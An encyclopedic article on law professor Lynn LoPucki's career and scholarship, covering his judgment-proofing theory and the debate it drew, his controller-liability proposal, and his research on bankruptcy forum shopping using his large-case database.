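# Lynn M. LoPucki: career and scholarship on bankruptcy, liability and legal entities

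## Education, law practice and teaching posts

Lynn M. LoPucki is an American law professor who writes about bankruptcy, secured lending and company law. He holds a chair at the University of Florida and is professor emeritus at the UCLA School of Law, where he taught from 1999 to 2022. The legal journalist Hilary Russ calls him a "long-time bankruptcy gadfly" in *Ch. 11 Venue Shopping Still A Thorn In LoPucki's Side* (2026).

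LoPucki's best-known work includes *The Death of Liability* (1996), on how businesses avoid paying court judgments, and *Courting Failure* (2005), on bankruptcy courts that compete for large cases. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) is about companies that a computer program runs with no human taking part. This subject is connected to bankruptcy because bankruptcy lawyers deal every day with the company as a legal person, which owns its own property, owes its own debts and can fail without ruining its owners. In all three works LoPucki asks what someone determined to exploit the law as it stands could do, which in *Algorithmic Entities* includes putting a program in control of a company.

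### From Michigan to Florida

LoPucki earned a bachelor's degree in economics (A.B., 1965) and a law degree (J.D. with honors, 1967) from the University of Michigan, then a master's in law (LL.M., 1970) from Harvard. His first three articles, published in 1969 and 1970, covered time limits on warranty claims, the "battle of the forms" between buyers and sellers who send each other conflicting contract terms, and whether a model consumer credit law served consumers or lenders. His CV, revised in June (LoPucki, 2026), lists nothing else between law school and 1972.

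Before he went into teaching, he practiced law in Gainesville, Florida, from 1972 to 1980, as a partner in two firms, LoPucki & LoPucki and Schwartz, Schwartz, LoPucki & Dearing. He worked mainly on bankruptcy, commercial law and corporate law, and did a good deal of litigation.

| Years | Law school | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 | University of Missouri–Kansas City | Associate professor |
| 1984–93 | University of Wisconsin | Associate professor; professor from 1988 |
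| 1993–96 | Washington University | William R. Orthwein Professor |
| 1996–99 | Cornell | A. Robert Noll Professor |
| 1999–2022 | UCLA | Security Pacific Bank Distinguished Professor |
| Since 2022 | University of Florida | Levin, Mabie & Levin Professor |

He also taught at Harvard as a visitor in 1997–98 and in the fall terms of 2006, 2008, 2009 and 2010.

These dates come from his CV, and some other pages differ. The American College of Bankruptcy's directory lists 1995 as the end of his time at Washington University and UCLA as his current post. LoPucki's own older website also still gives his UCLA title. UCLA Law says he retired in 2022, and the University of Florida Levin College of Law says he arrived there in August of that year. The move returned him to Gainesville, where he had practiced.

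LoPucki kept some contact with practice after 1980. He was scholar in residence at the San Francisco firm Heller, Ehrman, White & McAuliffe from January to April in both 1992 and 1993. Between 1993 and 1995 he advised the Chinese government on a law for liquidating foreign-invested companies. In 1997–98 he was senior adviser to the data study project of the National Bankruptcy Review Commission, which Congress set up to review US bankruptcy law. His research had also turned toward practice. At Wisconsin he and his colleague William Whitford studied how large public companies reorganize, and in 1994 he founded the Bankruptcy Research Database to collect such cases.

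### One boat dealer and its creditors

A few legal terms recur throughout LoPucki's writing, and a character from his teaching can illustrate them. Bonnie Brezhnev owns Bonnie's Boat World in *Secured Credit*, the 1995 casebook LoPucki wrote with Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor and later a US senator. Woodward's review of the book, *Empiricists and the Collapse of the Theory-Practice Dichotomy in the Large Classroom* (1996), describes how Bonnie borrows money to stock boats. The rest of the story here, including the numbers, is invented.

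Suppose the dealership is a corporation, a legal entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. A bank lends it $450,000 and takes the boats as collateral. That makes the bank a secured creditor, which can have the boats sold if the company defaults and collect from the proceeds before other creditors. The marina that rents the company a dock has only a promise of payment, so it is an unsecured creditor.

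An employee then carelessly repairs a fuel line, a boat burns, and an injured passenger wins $1 million in court. The careless repair is a tort, a wrongful harm for which the victim can sue without having a contract with the wrongdoer. The passenger becomes an unsecured creditor too, but never agreed to lend money.

If the boats sell for $500,000 and the company owns nothing else, the bank takes $450,000, and the passenger, the marina and everyone else share the remaining $50,000. Under limited liability, an entity's owners do not pay its debts beyond what they have put into it, so Bonnie owes the passenger nothing, provided she took no part in the repair.

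The company might instead file under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company reorganize its debts, usually while it keeps operating. Boat World would keep selling boats while a judge supervised the bargaining over who gets how much.

Nobody in this story has planned anything. LoPucki's work is about what changes when Bonnie's lawyer has seen the ending in advance.

### Systems and strategists

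LoPucki calls his method systems/strategic analysis. He describes it in *Corporate Charter Competition*, a 2017 CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarizing one of his articles. The analyst first chooses a law-related system and infers its goals from how it operates, regardless of what the statutes declare. The analyst then lists the strategies open to each participant and tests possible responses by asking what the participants would do next if the system closed a particular gap.

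In 1994, LoPucki and the legal scholar George Triantis published a study comparing how financially distressed companies reorganize in the United States and Canada. The two countries' insolvency statutes differed widely, yet similar companies went through much the same process in both. As Woodward reports, LoPucki and Triantis concluded that the two systems were bound to converge because the parts of each had to work together. If they are right, changing one rule without changing the pressures around it should have little effect. However, two neighboring countries with similar banks and businesses are a small sample for such a general claim.

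LoPucki and Walter Weyrauch, a law professor at the University of Florida, discuss the strategic half of the method at length in *A Theory of Legal Strategy* (2000). They defend a strategic view, in which lawyers and their clients largely construct the outcome of a case in a contest of skill. In the conventional view, judges produce the outcome by finding the facts and applying the law, while lawyers help by gathering material and arguing. Some strategies, such as persuasive argument, work only if a judge willingly accepts them. Others limit what the judge can do, such as choosing which cases to bring, building the record, planning transactions ahead or stirring up the press. The most drastic take the decision away from the judge by moving the case to another court, making it too slow or costly to finish, or settling it.

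Their main example is the 1980s fight between the oil companies Texaco and Pennzoil. In the conventional version, Pennzoil had an agreement in principle to buy Getty Oil, and Texaco persuaded Getty to sell to Texaco instead. A Houston jury found that Texaco had wrongfully interfered with a contract and awarded Pennzoil $10.53 billion. An appeals court cut $2 billion from the punitive damages. Texaco went into bankruptcy and settled for $3 billion.

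LoPucki and Weyrauch give a different account, in which Pennzoil was looking for a friendly court. Pennzoil first sued in Delaware. It also sued in Tulsa, where neither company had its headquarters or its charter, and secretly paid for a small fuel distributor's suit in Rhode Island. It then chose Houston, but to sue there it had to drop the Delaware case, which it could do freely only until Texaco filed an answer. Texaco hadn't filed one, though an experienced lawyer could have dictated it in half an hour. Pennzoil dropped the case without the warning that local custom called for and refiled in Houston fifteen minutes later. LoPucki and Weyrauch say Pennzoil would probably have lost in Delaware and could not have won more than about $800 million there.

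Two days after the case went to a Houston judge, Pennzoil's lead lawyer gave $10,000 to that judge's reelection campaign. Texaco thought the claim was so weak that it offered no evidence on damages, so the jury had only Pennzoil's figures.

As the judgment approached, Texaco moved a chemical plant and a huge refinery into subsidiaries, which would not owe Pennzoil the money. Pennzoil might have had the transfer undone as a fraud on creditors, but only by bringing another lawsuit, and meanwhile its claim could not attach to the plants. Texaco also went to a federal court in White Plains, New York, where the judge cut the bond it needed for its appeal from $11 billion to $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed him in April 1987. LoPucki wrote about putting property out of a judgment's reach in *The Death of Liability* and about shopping for a court in *Courting Failure*.

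Economists also study strategy, but in their models a person usually either obeys a rule and gets what he can under it, or breaks it and takes the penalty. The legal strategist, as LoPucki and Weyrauch describe him, often wants to defeat the rule and escape the penalty as well. An economist may suppose that a large enough damages award will make Boat World careful with fuel lines, but LoPucki's strategist arranges for Boat World to have no money to pay the award.

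One spectacular lawsuit, retold with hindsight, can't establish that strategy usually beats law. LoPucki and Weyrauch argue more generally that a little doubt about each of a lawsuit's many issues adds up to a lot of doubt about the whole case. For illustration, if a lawsuit has twenty independent issues, each 95 percent certain to go the expected way, the chance that all twenty do is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. A skilled lawyer raises more issues and tries to shift the odds on each.

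The argument is weakest where it moves from "something unexpected will happen" to "the result will change". LoPucki himself had argued in 1996 that people can predict the outcome of a whole case better than the individual rulings that supposedly produce it, because community expectations pull the result back toward the usual outcome. He and Weyrauch concede that this limits what strategy can achieve. Their conclusion that strategy matters more than law therefore applies within the range of outcomes that a community will accept. The width of that range in a given field can't be derived from the theory and has to be determined empirically.

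They also explain why the subject had so little theory. Practicing lawyers know the most about legal strategy but have reasons to keep quiet, because others may think a strategy unethical and it tends to stop working once the other side has heard it. As a remedy, they propose redesigning legal systems to offer fewer openings.

### Teaching the method

LoPucki's *The Debtor Creditor Game* (1984) is a large simulation for teaching bankruptcy practice, with a player's manual, a teacher's manual and a computer program. About 40 law schools have used it, according to UCLA Law. In 1985 he published *Strategies for Creditors in Bankruptcy Proceedings*, a book for practitioners that is now in its seventh edition.

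*Secured Credit* brought the approach into an ordinary law school course. American law students mostly learn from casebooks, which are collections of appeals court opinions with notes. Woodward counted about 275 pages of cases in this one's 791 pages; the rest was mostly explanation and problems. LoPucki and Warren also reversed the usual order, which starts with the loan agreement and ends with default. They began with what a creditor can do when the borrower doesn't pay, since that is what the lender is buying. In the Boat World chapter, students have to explain why a lender sends someone to count the boats and how that person would catch a cheating dealer. The statute doesn't help with either question, so students need to know how the business works.

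Another problem in the book illustrates nearly the whole method. After a borrower goes bankrupt, the trustee, who gathers the borrower's property for its creditors, asks the lender's lawyer for the loan papers. The lawyer finds a blank where the description of the collateral should be. The blank leaves the lender unsecured, with no priority over the other unsecured creditors. Filling it in now would be illegal, but the only copy that matters is in the lender's own file, and the lender would probably get away with it. LoPucki and Warren ask what the lawyer should do, and whether a rule is any good if it leaves the evidence with the party that gains by altering it.

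Woodward thought that such problems would teach students to think like business lawyers. The drawbacks he saw were that students miss some technical detail and reach the hard question of which creditor has priority over which late in the term, when they are tired. His praise is an experienced teacher's judgment of the book, not a measurement of what students learned from it, and he thanks LoPucki for comments on his drafts. Teachers kept using the book, which reached a tenth edition in 2024 under its later title, *Secured Transactions*, with Robert Lawless and Pamela Foohey as additional authors. A companion, *Commercial Transactions*, is in its eighth edition.

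VisiLaw, another of his teaching projects, is a patented system for marking up statutes to make them easier to read. LoPucki and Warren published a marked edition of the bankruptcy and secured lending statutes, and he has published *The Readable Delaware General Corporation Law* every year since 2014.

His newest casebook, *Business Associations* (Aspen Publishing), written with Andrew Verstein of UCLA, applies the approach to companies. It covers one function at a time, such as decision-making, finance or lawsuits by investors. Older books go through partnerships, then corporations, then limited liability companies (LLCs), and repeat much of the same material. In slides that the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2020) posted from its annual meeting, LoPucki explained the change by saying that the types of entity "are all the same". He argued that states are free to copy one another's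 business laws and commonly do, and that competition pushes drafters toward the same text. The remaining subject to teach is the variety of contracts by which people finance and govern a company, whatever its label.

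## The Death of Liability: how businesses avoid paying judgments

In the Boat World story, the bank collected and the injured passenger mostly didn't, though nobody had planned it. LoPucki's *The Death of Liability*, published in the Yale Law Journal in 1996, considers what happens when businesses do plan for that result. The article opens with a poker game in which the chips are the players' wealth and whoever loses a lawsuit pays only from the chips already in the pot. No rule requires players to put chips in, and a player with nothing in the pot can keep playing and still win. LoPucki predicted that soon hardly anyone would leave much in the pot.

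When a court holds a company liable, it enters a judgment for a sum of money, which is worth only what the winner can collect. American courts generally don't jail people for debt. A sheriff can seize and sell property, but only if the debtor owns it, it lies within the court's territory, and no lender has a prior claim that uses up its value. A debtor whose wealth falls outside those limits is judgment proof. Money judgments also enforce much of environmental, labor, patent and civil rights law, so LoPucki thought far more was at risk than payments to accident victims. He made an exception for contracts, because a bank that distrusts a small company can have the owners guarantee the loan personally, while an accident victim has no chance to arrange such protection beforehand.

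### Four ways to leave nothing to collect

Small businesses mostly use secured debt to avoid paying judgments. The company borrows against everything it has until the loans exceed what a forced sale would bring. Someone with a judgment can still try to force the sale, but it costs money and yields nothing, so many give up. If one persists, the owners can set up a second company to buy the property and continue the business, leaving the judgment with the first. Prices at forced sales can be very low. LoPucki cites a tax sale at which a buyer paid $325 for property that soon resold for $39,500. Owners can do something similar in Chapter 11 under a judge's supervision, and a company that emerges with its property fully mortgaged can file again after the next accident.

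Individuals can also use exemptions, state and federal laws that put certain property beyond creditors' reach. In 1996 Florida and Texas protected family homes worth millions of dollars. Exemptions protect more when combined with a loan. In one of LoPucki's examples, a debtor owns a $600,000 Learjet, owes a friendly lender $600,000 on it and has a $5,000 exemption he can use on any property. His other creditors get nothing from the plane and can't force its sale.

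LoPucki illustrates the use of foreign havens with the example of an American doctor who has a house, a medical practice and a brokerage account, each worth about $1 million. The doctor transfers all three to a trust in the Cook Islands, names himself the sole beneficiary, and goes on living in the house and treating patients. Cook Islands courts won't enforce an American judgment against the trust. If an American judge orders the doctor to bring the money home, the trust's terms require the trustee to ignore any instruction he gives under duress. The judge could jail him for contempt, but the doctor would answer that he is unable to comply. LoPucki doubted that American courts would make full use of their contempt power, since doing so would come close to reviving imprisonment for debt.

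Large companies have a fourth method, which is to keep their assets in one company and their risky operations in another. Suppose a corporate group has $99 million in the parent company and $1 million in a subsidiary that does the dangerous work. The subsidiary injures someone, who wins a $30 million judgment against it. If the court respects the separation between the two companies, the victim collects at most $1 million, or about 3 cents on the dollar. If a single company had held all $100 million, the victim could have collected the full judgment.

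Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a corporation and its owners. LoPucki cited the legal scholar Robert Thompson's study of 1,583 published opinions, which found that courts did so in about 37 percent of cases against corporate owners and about 26 percent of injury cases within corporate groups. Even if published opinions overstate the rate, that is a worrying risk for a parent with $99 million to lose. LoPucki answered that judges almost never disregard a subsidiary merely because it has too little money. A careful planner can therefore underfund the subsidiary and avoid the other grounds for disregarding it, such as having the parent run its daily operations.

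### Zero-Asset Exxon

LoPucki thought asset securitization removed nearly all the remaining risk. In a securitization, a company sells assets that bring in money, such as unpaid customer bills, to a separate entity, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. Because outsiders own and control the entity, a court has little reason to treat it and the company as one business. In principle, a company can sell anything this way, including a factory or a ship, and lease it back.

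To find the limit, LoPucki imagined a "Zero-Asset Exxon" that sells everything it owns, pays the proceeds to its shareholders as dividends and rents the assets back. Its tankers and refineries run as before, but the victims of its next spill find nothing to seize. They might challenge the dividends as a fraud on creditors, but they would have to pursue tens of thousands of shareholders, generally within four years. Exxon could avoid that challenge by forming a new company with almost no money and renting the assets to it, which would leave no transfer for a court to undo.

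LoPucki predicted an economy in which "there will be entities that own things and entities that do things." He expected it soon because record keeping had become cheap. A court is more likely to respect subsidiaries as separate companies if they keep separate accounts, which used to take a lot of clerical work. With computers, a corporate treasurer can manage one pool of cash while software records every transfer as a loan or repayment between subsidiaries, with interest, in case a court examines the accounts.

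The real Exxon did none of this. The *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, belonged to a $100 million subsidiary, but the parent publicly accepted responsibility within a day and eventually faced about $9 billion in liability. LoPucki thought hiding behind the subsidiary would have failed and probably made things worse.

LoPucki gave other reasons why the largest companies were seldom judgment proof. One was that liability cost them little. In a survey of 729 fairly large American and Canadian firms, liability costs were about a quarter of one percent of revenue, or roughly $5 million a year for the average firm. Managers also had reason to resist, because a judgment-proof company has to go through bankruptcy now and then to shed its debts. LoPucki and Whitford had found that 95 percent of chief executives lost their jobs when a large company went through bankruptcy.

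LoPucki expected these restraints to weaken as costs fell and a few pioneers made the practice respectable, much as large companies had lost their fear of Chapter 11 in the 1980s. This is the most speculative step in his argument, because it predicts what companies will do from what they can do.

### White looks for the trend

In *Corporate judgment proofing*, James J. White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reads LoPucki as making the factual claim that American businesses are already judgment proofing themselves and that more of them will. In 1998, he checked this claim against Compustat, a database with financial information on almost all American public companies. From the data on secured debt, assets relative to liabilities, and insurance, he concluded that LoPucki's story was "fictional".

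White chose public companies because he thought few private companies could do enough damage to create a serious social problem. He argued that insurance usually covers ordinary accidents and that most individuals have always been judgment proof, so the remaining concern was mass injuries such as those from asbestos or breast implants.

LoPucki replied the same year in *Virtual Judgment Proofing* that public companies publish consolidated accounts, which add the parent and its subsidiaries together. The group with $99 million in one company and $1 million in the other would appear in Compustat as a business with $100 million, easily able to pay a $30 million judgment. He also objected that the data left out more than 99.9 percent of American firms.

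The point about consolidated accounts is a good one, since White could not have found the structure he was looking for in his data, but it doesn't show that the structure is common. Better evidence comes from LoPucki and Whitford's study of the 43 largest bankruptcy reorganizations of the 1980s. LoPucki had reported in 1996 that in nine of them, unsecured creditors recovered very different percentages depending on which company in the group owed them money. The legal separation between subsidiaries did hold in these cases, although this doesn't tell us how many groups had set it up to protect assets from accident victims' claims.

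The 99.9 percent figure is less damaging, because White left private firms out on purpose and a count of firms is a poor measure of who causes the harm. He may still have dismissed private firms too quickly. A small private firm can do a large company's dangerous work, and LoPucki had cited a 1990 news report that Royal Dutch/Shell would send oil to the United States on independent tankers rather than risk paying to clean up spills. Insured firms can also have too little coverage. In the survey LoPucki used, firms with revenues of $100 million to $500 million most commonly carried extra liability coverage of only $31 million to $50 million.

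The two men also disputed what bankruptcy records showed. LoPucki reported that unsecured creditors received something in 12 to 13 percent of liquidations in 1967–68 and in 3 percent in 1991–92. His 1996 article had put the share at 20 percent for 1976 and 5 percent for 1991–92. The combined figures don't show a steady fall, since the share was higher in 1976 than in 1967–68, but both sets show that unsecured creditors almost never received anything in a liquidation by the early 1990s.

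That fits LoPucki's account of small businesses, whose lenders could take collateral more easily after the states adopted the Uniform Commercial Code in the 1960s, but it is weak evidence for anything more. The share could also have fallen because more of the bankrupt debtors were individuals with little property, and a count of failed debtors doesn't measure what large, healthy companies are doing.

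### Would it pay?

In *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999), Steven Schwarcz, a Duke law professor and securitization expert, argued that most of these schemes would lose money. He pointed out that a company selling its assets to a stranger gets their value back, often in cash. If Exxon sells a refinery and keeps the money, its victims can collect it. The company becomes judgment proof only when it pays the proceeds out to shareholders, which can bring taxes, bad publicity and even personal or criminal liability. Two unrelated companies could still agree to enrich themselves at the expense of future victims, but Schwarcz expected that the company helping the other would find the deal too costly.

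Deals between a parent and its subsidiary are more tempting, because only the controlling company has to come out ahead. Schwarcz considered them an old problem that existing law handles well enough. Despite his title, he conceded that theory alone can't predict how far such deals will spread, and he relied on data to argue that they wouldn't. Charles Mooney sided with him in *Judgment proofing, bankruptcy policy, and the dark side of tort liability*, a comment in the same issue of the Stanford Law Review, and called the rebuttal comprehensive.

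Schwarcz was right about the dividend, and LoPucki had already admitted in a footnote that few companies paid out the money they raised through securitization. LoPucki's one real example was Holiday Corporation, which borrowed $1.225 billion in 1987 and used part of it for a dividend of $65 a share. This was ordinary borrowing, not securitization, but it also left less for anyone who might later sue.

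LoPucki had also answered a version of the irrationality charge in 1996. The law professor Stephen Presser had argued that nobody invests in order to lose, so shareholders gain little from protection that matters only once their company has failed. LoPucki replied with the example of a project that costs 40, produces 100, and has an even chance of also causing 130 of harm to other people. In the first version below, the investors put up all the money. In the second, secured lenders supply 30 of the 40 and are repaid before the victims. The victims' losses are calculated from his figures.

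| Average result | No secured loan | Secured loan of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Investors and lenders | +10 | +25 |
| Harm left unpaid | −15 | −30 |
| Society as a whole | −5 | −5 |

The project is bad for society with or without the loan. With the loan, the people financing it are better off by 15, all of which comes from the victims. Shareholders benefit even before an accident, because lenders who face less risk charge less interest, which makes the shares worth more from the start. They can sell before anything goes wrong.

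This refutes Presser's point but only partly answers Schwarcz. He accepted that there was value to be taken but doubted that it covered the costs, which LoPucki's example leaves out. The structure in the table is profitable if lawyers, taxes and a bad reputation cost less than 15 in total, but neither side's theory is enough to determine whether they do.

Che and Spier (2008) formally modeled the borrowing problem in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*. In their model, an entrepreneur short of money raises capital for a business that may injure bystanders, and shields the assets with senior debt, which is repaid before the victims are. Surprisingly, for a given amount of borrowing, senior debt makes the entrepreneur more careful than junior debt or outside shareholders would.

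LoPucki's project can illustrate why. Suppose one lender supplies the whole 40 and the risk-free interest rate is zero. A senior lender gets the 40 back whether or not there is an accident, so the owner keeps 60 if there is no accident. A junior lender gets nothing after an accident and has to ask for 80 when there isn't one, which leaves the owner only 20. The owner therefore has more reason to prevent an accident when the lender is senior.

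In Che and Spier's model, the entrepreneur borrows too much. LoPucki had long favored paying accident victims before secured lenders. In the model, this stops the excess borrowing but also makes the entrepreneur less careful. Che and Spier prefer to pay lenders first up to a fixed limit and rank any further debt behind the victims. Their model supports LoPucki on the incentive to judgment proof, at least for a business that is short of money, but it does not show how often large companies act on that incentive.

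### From shareholders to controllers

The most direct remedy would be to abolish limited liability for torts, as Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman had proposed in 1991 in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. They reject the usual view that raising capital efficiently means accepting excessive risk-taking. Under their plan, shareholders would pay the company's unpaid tort damages in proportion to the stock they held.

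In 1996 LoPucki listed ways shareholders could avoid paying a company's judgments if the law ended their limited liability. Small shareholders could refuse to pay, since few victims would bring tens of thousands of lawsuits for $100 apiece. Mutual funds could rewrite their records to make their customers the direct owners of the stock. Investors could hold each company's shares in a separate trust. He also adopted law professor Joseph Grundfest's point that foreign investors could buy the shares through companies in countries that kept limited liability. He thought it hopeless to trace whose money was ultimately behind every share.

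He was equally pessimistic about the other remedies. If everyone who supplied a business with assets were liable for its accidents, large firms could break up into small contractors with no assets to lose. Requiring every business to prove it can pay judgments might work, but it would shut people of modest means out of much of the economy. He even acknowledged that the death of liability "might not be such a bad thing", because published information about who had caused harm might deter people from causing it instead.

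Thirty years later, LoPucki supports a version of the remedy he had criticized. In *Against Limited Liability*, forthcoming in the Boston University Law Review, LoPucki (2026) proposes a federal law that would make the beneficial owners of any entity doing business in the United States liable for its torts. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls an entity. LoPucki calls the rule controller liability. It builds on law professor Nina Mendelson's 2002 proposal to hold controlling shareholders liable, but it depends on actual control rather than the capacity to control, and it reaches controllers who own no shares. Whoever controlled the entity at the time of the wrongful act would be liable, even if they sold it before the damage appeared.

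In a summary he published in April 2026, LoPucki calls limited liability for torts "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes". He says that even the largest businesses increasingly run dangerous operations through underfunded subsidiaries, the trend White had denied. He also lists technologies that could cause ever-larger disasters, with artificial intelligence first, then cyber-warfare, virus laboratories, space littering, abandoned oil and gas wells, and climate manipulation. He expects the entities behind them to have neither the means nor the intention to pay.

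LoPucki relies on an estimate by the law professor Michael Simkovic (2018) that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to other people in 2017, about 20 percent of US economic output. LoPucki thinks the true figure is probably much higher. In the article's abstract, however, he describes the 20 percent as a loss to the economy rather than a shift of risk and loss to other people. In his own 1996 example, the secured loan raises the harm left unpaid from 15 to 30 while society's loss stays at 5. The economy's loss could therefore be much smaller than $4.3 trillion, and the estimate alone can't show that limited liability is the country's largest economic drag, which he suggests in the abstract it may be.

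The new proposal answers two of his old objections. Victims could usually sue one controller instead of thousands of shareholders, and ordinary investors would keep limited liability. Courts would have to find out who runs the business, which is difficult, but less so than tracing the source of every dollar invested in it.

LoPucki's approach is harder to apply to foreign owners. He would make controllers everywhere consent to the jurisdiction of American courts and bar anyone with an unpaid judgment from doing business in the United States. He would also impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that shield them. In 1996, he doubted that the American political system would accept far milder measures.

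He had also shown in 1996 how a wealthy individual can become judgment proof, and a controller could use the same methods, such as putting a fortune into a Florida house or a Cook Islands trust. In a public company with scattered shareholders, the person in control may be an executive whose entire wealth would cover only a small fraction of the damages from a $9 billion oil spill. A ban on doing business would give controllers who can pay a strong reason to do so, and to insure in advance, but it would not produce money from those who can't.

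## The bankruptcy database and Courting Failure

In their dispute over judgment proofing, LoPucki and White had to argue from company accounts that hid the structures in question. For large bankruptcies, LoPucki had better records, which he had collected himself. He and Whitford wrote about the 43 reorganizations they studied in a series of articles from 1990 to 1993. In *Chapter 11's Expanding Universe*, Baird (2015) credits them with the first clear picture of how large companies reorganize. In *Patterns in the Bankruptcy Reorganization of Large, Publicly Held Companies, 1979-1988*, they recorded each company's finances, what its unsecured creditors and shareholders received, and where and when it filed. One of the articles, published in 1991, dealt with forum shopping, in which a party chooses the court most likely to favor it.

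### The database

In 1994 this work grew into the Bankruptcy Research Database. According to *Courting Failure* (LoPucki, 2005), a case qualifies if the company was public and had assets of more than $100 million in 1980 dollars, or about $220 million in 2005. A company counts as public if it had to file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission in at least one of the three years before bankruptcy. The database covers every such case since October 1, 1979, when the current Bankruptcy Code took effect. It held 683 cases in 2005 and more than a thousand by 2015, with hundreds of data fields for each.

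The database includes every bankruptcy of a large public company, so researchers don't need to check whether its cases are representative of that group. It excludes private companies. LoPucki estimated in 2005 that 80 to 90 percent of the companies big enough to qualify were public, but many of today's large bankruptcies involve private companies owned by investment funds.

Baird calls the database the first source everyone turns to for information on large bankruptcies. A shorter version is free online, so readers can rerun most of the statistics in *Courting Failure*. LoPucki and Joseph Doherty, a UCLA researcher, also used the database for a 2011 book on what lawyers and other professionals charge in these cases.

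Collection stopped in 2022, the year LoPucki moved from UCLA to the University of Florida Levin College of Law. The college gives no reason, but says he is working on a new database that will cover 2022 to the present.

### How a company chooses its court

The United States has bankruptcy courts in about 200 places, all applying the same federal law. Zywicki explains in *Is Forum-Shopping Corrupting America's Bankruptcy Courts?*, a 2005 review of LoPucki's book, that a venue statute lets a company file where it has its domicile, main place of business or main assets. It can also file wherever an affiliated company already has a case. In 1988 Helen Balick, then Delaware's only bankruptcy judge, ruled that a corporation's domicile is the state that chartered it. More than half of large public companies have Delaware charters.

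Suppose Boat World had grown into a national chain with its headquarters in Florida, a Delaware charter and a subsidiary that runs one shop in Manhattan. It could file for bankruptcy in Florida or Delaware, or the subsidiary could file in Manhattan and the parent could follow it there minutes later.

Companies soon used these options. During the 1980s only one large public company, Phoenix Steel, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, where it had its only plant. Delaware received two of the country's 29 such cases in 1990 and 13 of 15 in 1996.

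Judges have less obvious reasons to want big cases, which bring more work for the same salary ($142,324 when LoPucki wrote). He thinks some judges want the power and celebrity, and better prospects if they return to practice. He puts more weight on the influence of local bankruptcy lawyers, who often helped the judge get the job and whose opinions count when the judge seeks a second 14-year term. Those lawyers lose fees if big local companies file elsewhere. In Boston, where the judges refused to compete, only 4 of the 24 local companies that had filed since 1982 filed there. One Boston judge had published an opinion refusing to exempt bankrupt retailers from state and local rules on closing-down sales, though courts in other cities would exempt them.

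LoPucki calls the executives, lawyers, banks and investment bankers who choose the court "case placers". He argues that courts competing for cases gave them higher fees, looser rules on conflicts of interest and releases from liability, and allowed bonuses for managers who had led their companies into trouble. He concedes that competition also made judges more courteous, easier to reach and more predictable.

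His main example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Its headquarters stood seven blocks from the Houston bankruptcy court, but it filed in New York, where a subsidiary had 57 employees. Under bankruptcy law, an outside trustee is supposed to take over a company whose managers have committed fraud. Creditors asked the judge to appoint one and to move the case to Houston. The judge refused to move the case and delayed the trustee hearing until he had brokered a deal that left most of the management in place. By mid-2002 Global Crossing, Adelphia and WorldCom, whose managers also faced fraud accusations, had filed in New York too.

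LoPucki sees those three filings as the market's response to the handling of Enron. They fit his account, but he says there were also other reasons to choose New York. Many of the leading bankruptcy lawyers worked there, and Delaware was short of judges.

### Which companies failed again

A judge may approve a Chapter 11 plan only after finding that the company isn't likely to need another reorganization or a liquidation, unless the plan proposes one. A second bankruptcy is therefore a sign that something went wrong in the first.

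LoPucki and Kalin (2001), in *The Failure of Public Company Bankruptcies in Delaware and New York*, counted second bankruptcies among 127 companies whose plans won court approval from 1991 to 1996. By February 2000, 9 of the 30 Delaware companies (30 percent) had filed again, compared with 23 percent in New York and 4 of 75 (5 percent) elsewhere. Delaware's cases were on average more recent, so its companies had less time to fail. To allow for this, LoPucki's slides, *Large Delaware and New York Reorganization Cases Fail at a Higher Rate*, give yearly rates of 7.9 percent in Delaware, 4.8 percent in New York and 1.1 percent elsewhere.

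The next study, LoPucki and Doherty's *Why Are Delaware and New York Bankruptcy Reorganizations Failing?* (2002), covered the 98 companies that were still public and operating when they came out of bankruptcy in the same period. It followed each company for a full five years and looked for other kinds of failure.

| In the five years after bankruptcy | Delaware (26) | New York (16) | Other courts (56) |
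|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filed for bankruptcy again | 42% | 19% | 4% |
| Liquidated, or merged in distress | 24% | 25% | 13% |
| Any of these | 54% | 31% | 14% |
| Average yearly profit, relative to company size | −9% | −3% | +1% |

The differences in the second row could easily be due to chance, but those in the other three are very unlikely to be. In Delaware, 11 of 26 companies refiled, compared with 2 of 56 in the other courts.

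### Did Delaware cause the failures?

In *Whither the Race* (2001), Vanderbilt law professors Rasmussen and Thomas, who thank LoPucki for sharing his database, accepted LoPucki and Kalin's facts but rejected their conclusions. They objected mainly that the study didn't properly separate two kinds of case. In an ordinary Chapter 11 case, the company bargains with its creditors after filing, often for more than a year. In a prepackaged case, the company agrees on a plan with its main creditors before filing and uses the court to bind the holdouts, which takes about a month.

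A prepackaged case can reduce a company's debts but is a poor way to fix its business. Managers may not know whether the business also needs fixing until the debt is gone. Rasmussen and Thomas suggest that it is sensible to try the cheap procedure first, and that a second, fuller bankruptcy then shows only that the business had problems too. They also thought the statistics were fragile, because the finding that prepackaged cases failed more often in Delaware would have lost its statistical significance if the study had included two earlier cases from other courts.

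Prepackaging was more common in Delaware, at 14 of the 26 cases in the 2002 study against 13 of 72 elsewhere. But when LoPucki and Doherty separated prepackaged cases from ordinary ones, they found that half of Delaware's prepackaged companies filed again and none of the 13 elsewhere did. Among ordinary cases, 4 of 12 companies filed again in Delaware, 3 of 13 in New York and 2 of 46 in the other courts. So prepackaging alone can't explain Delaware's higher refiling rate, although different outcomes for a handful of companies would change these numbers a lot.

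Rasmussen and Thomas had also complained that the comparison left out New York. *Beyond Recidivism*, from a 2006 Buffalo Law Review symposium on LoPucki's book, compares Delaware with the rest of the country in the same way, and notes that New York's rate was higher than the rest of the country's but lower than Delaware's.

David Skeel, a law professor who defended the Delaware court, suggested that it might have had harder cases, involving companies with worse business problems or more complicated debts. LoPucki and Doherty tested eleven measures, including debts, losses, size and industry, and found none that could explain Delaware's results. Eight of them measured how much financial trouble a company was in before it filed, and none of these predicted failure.

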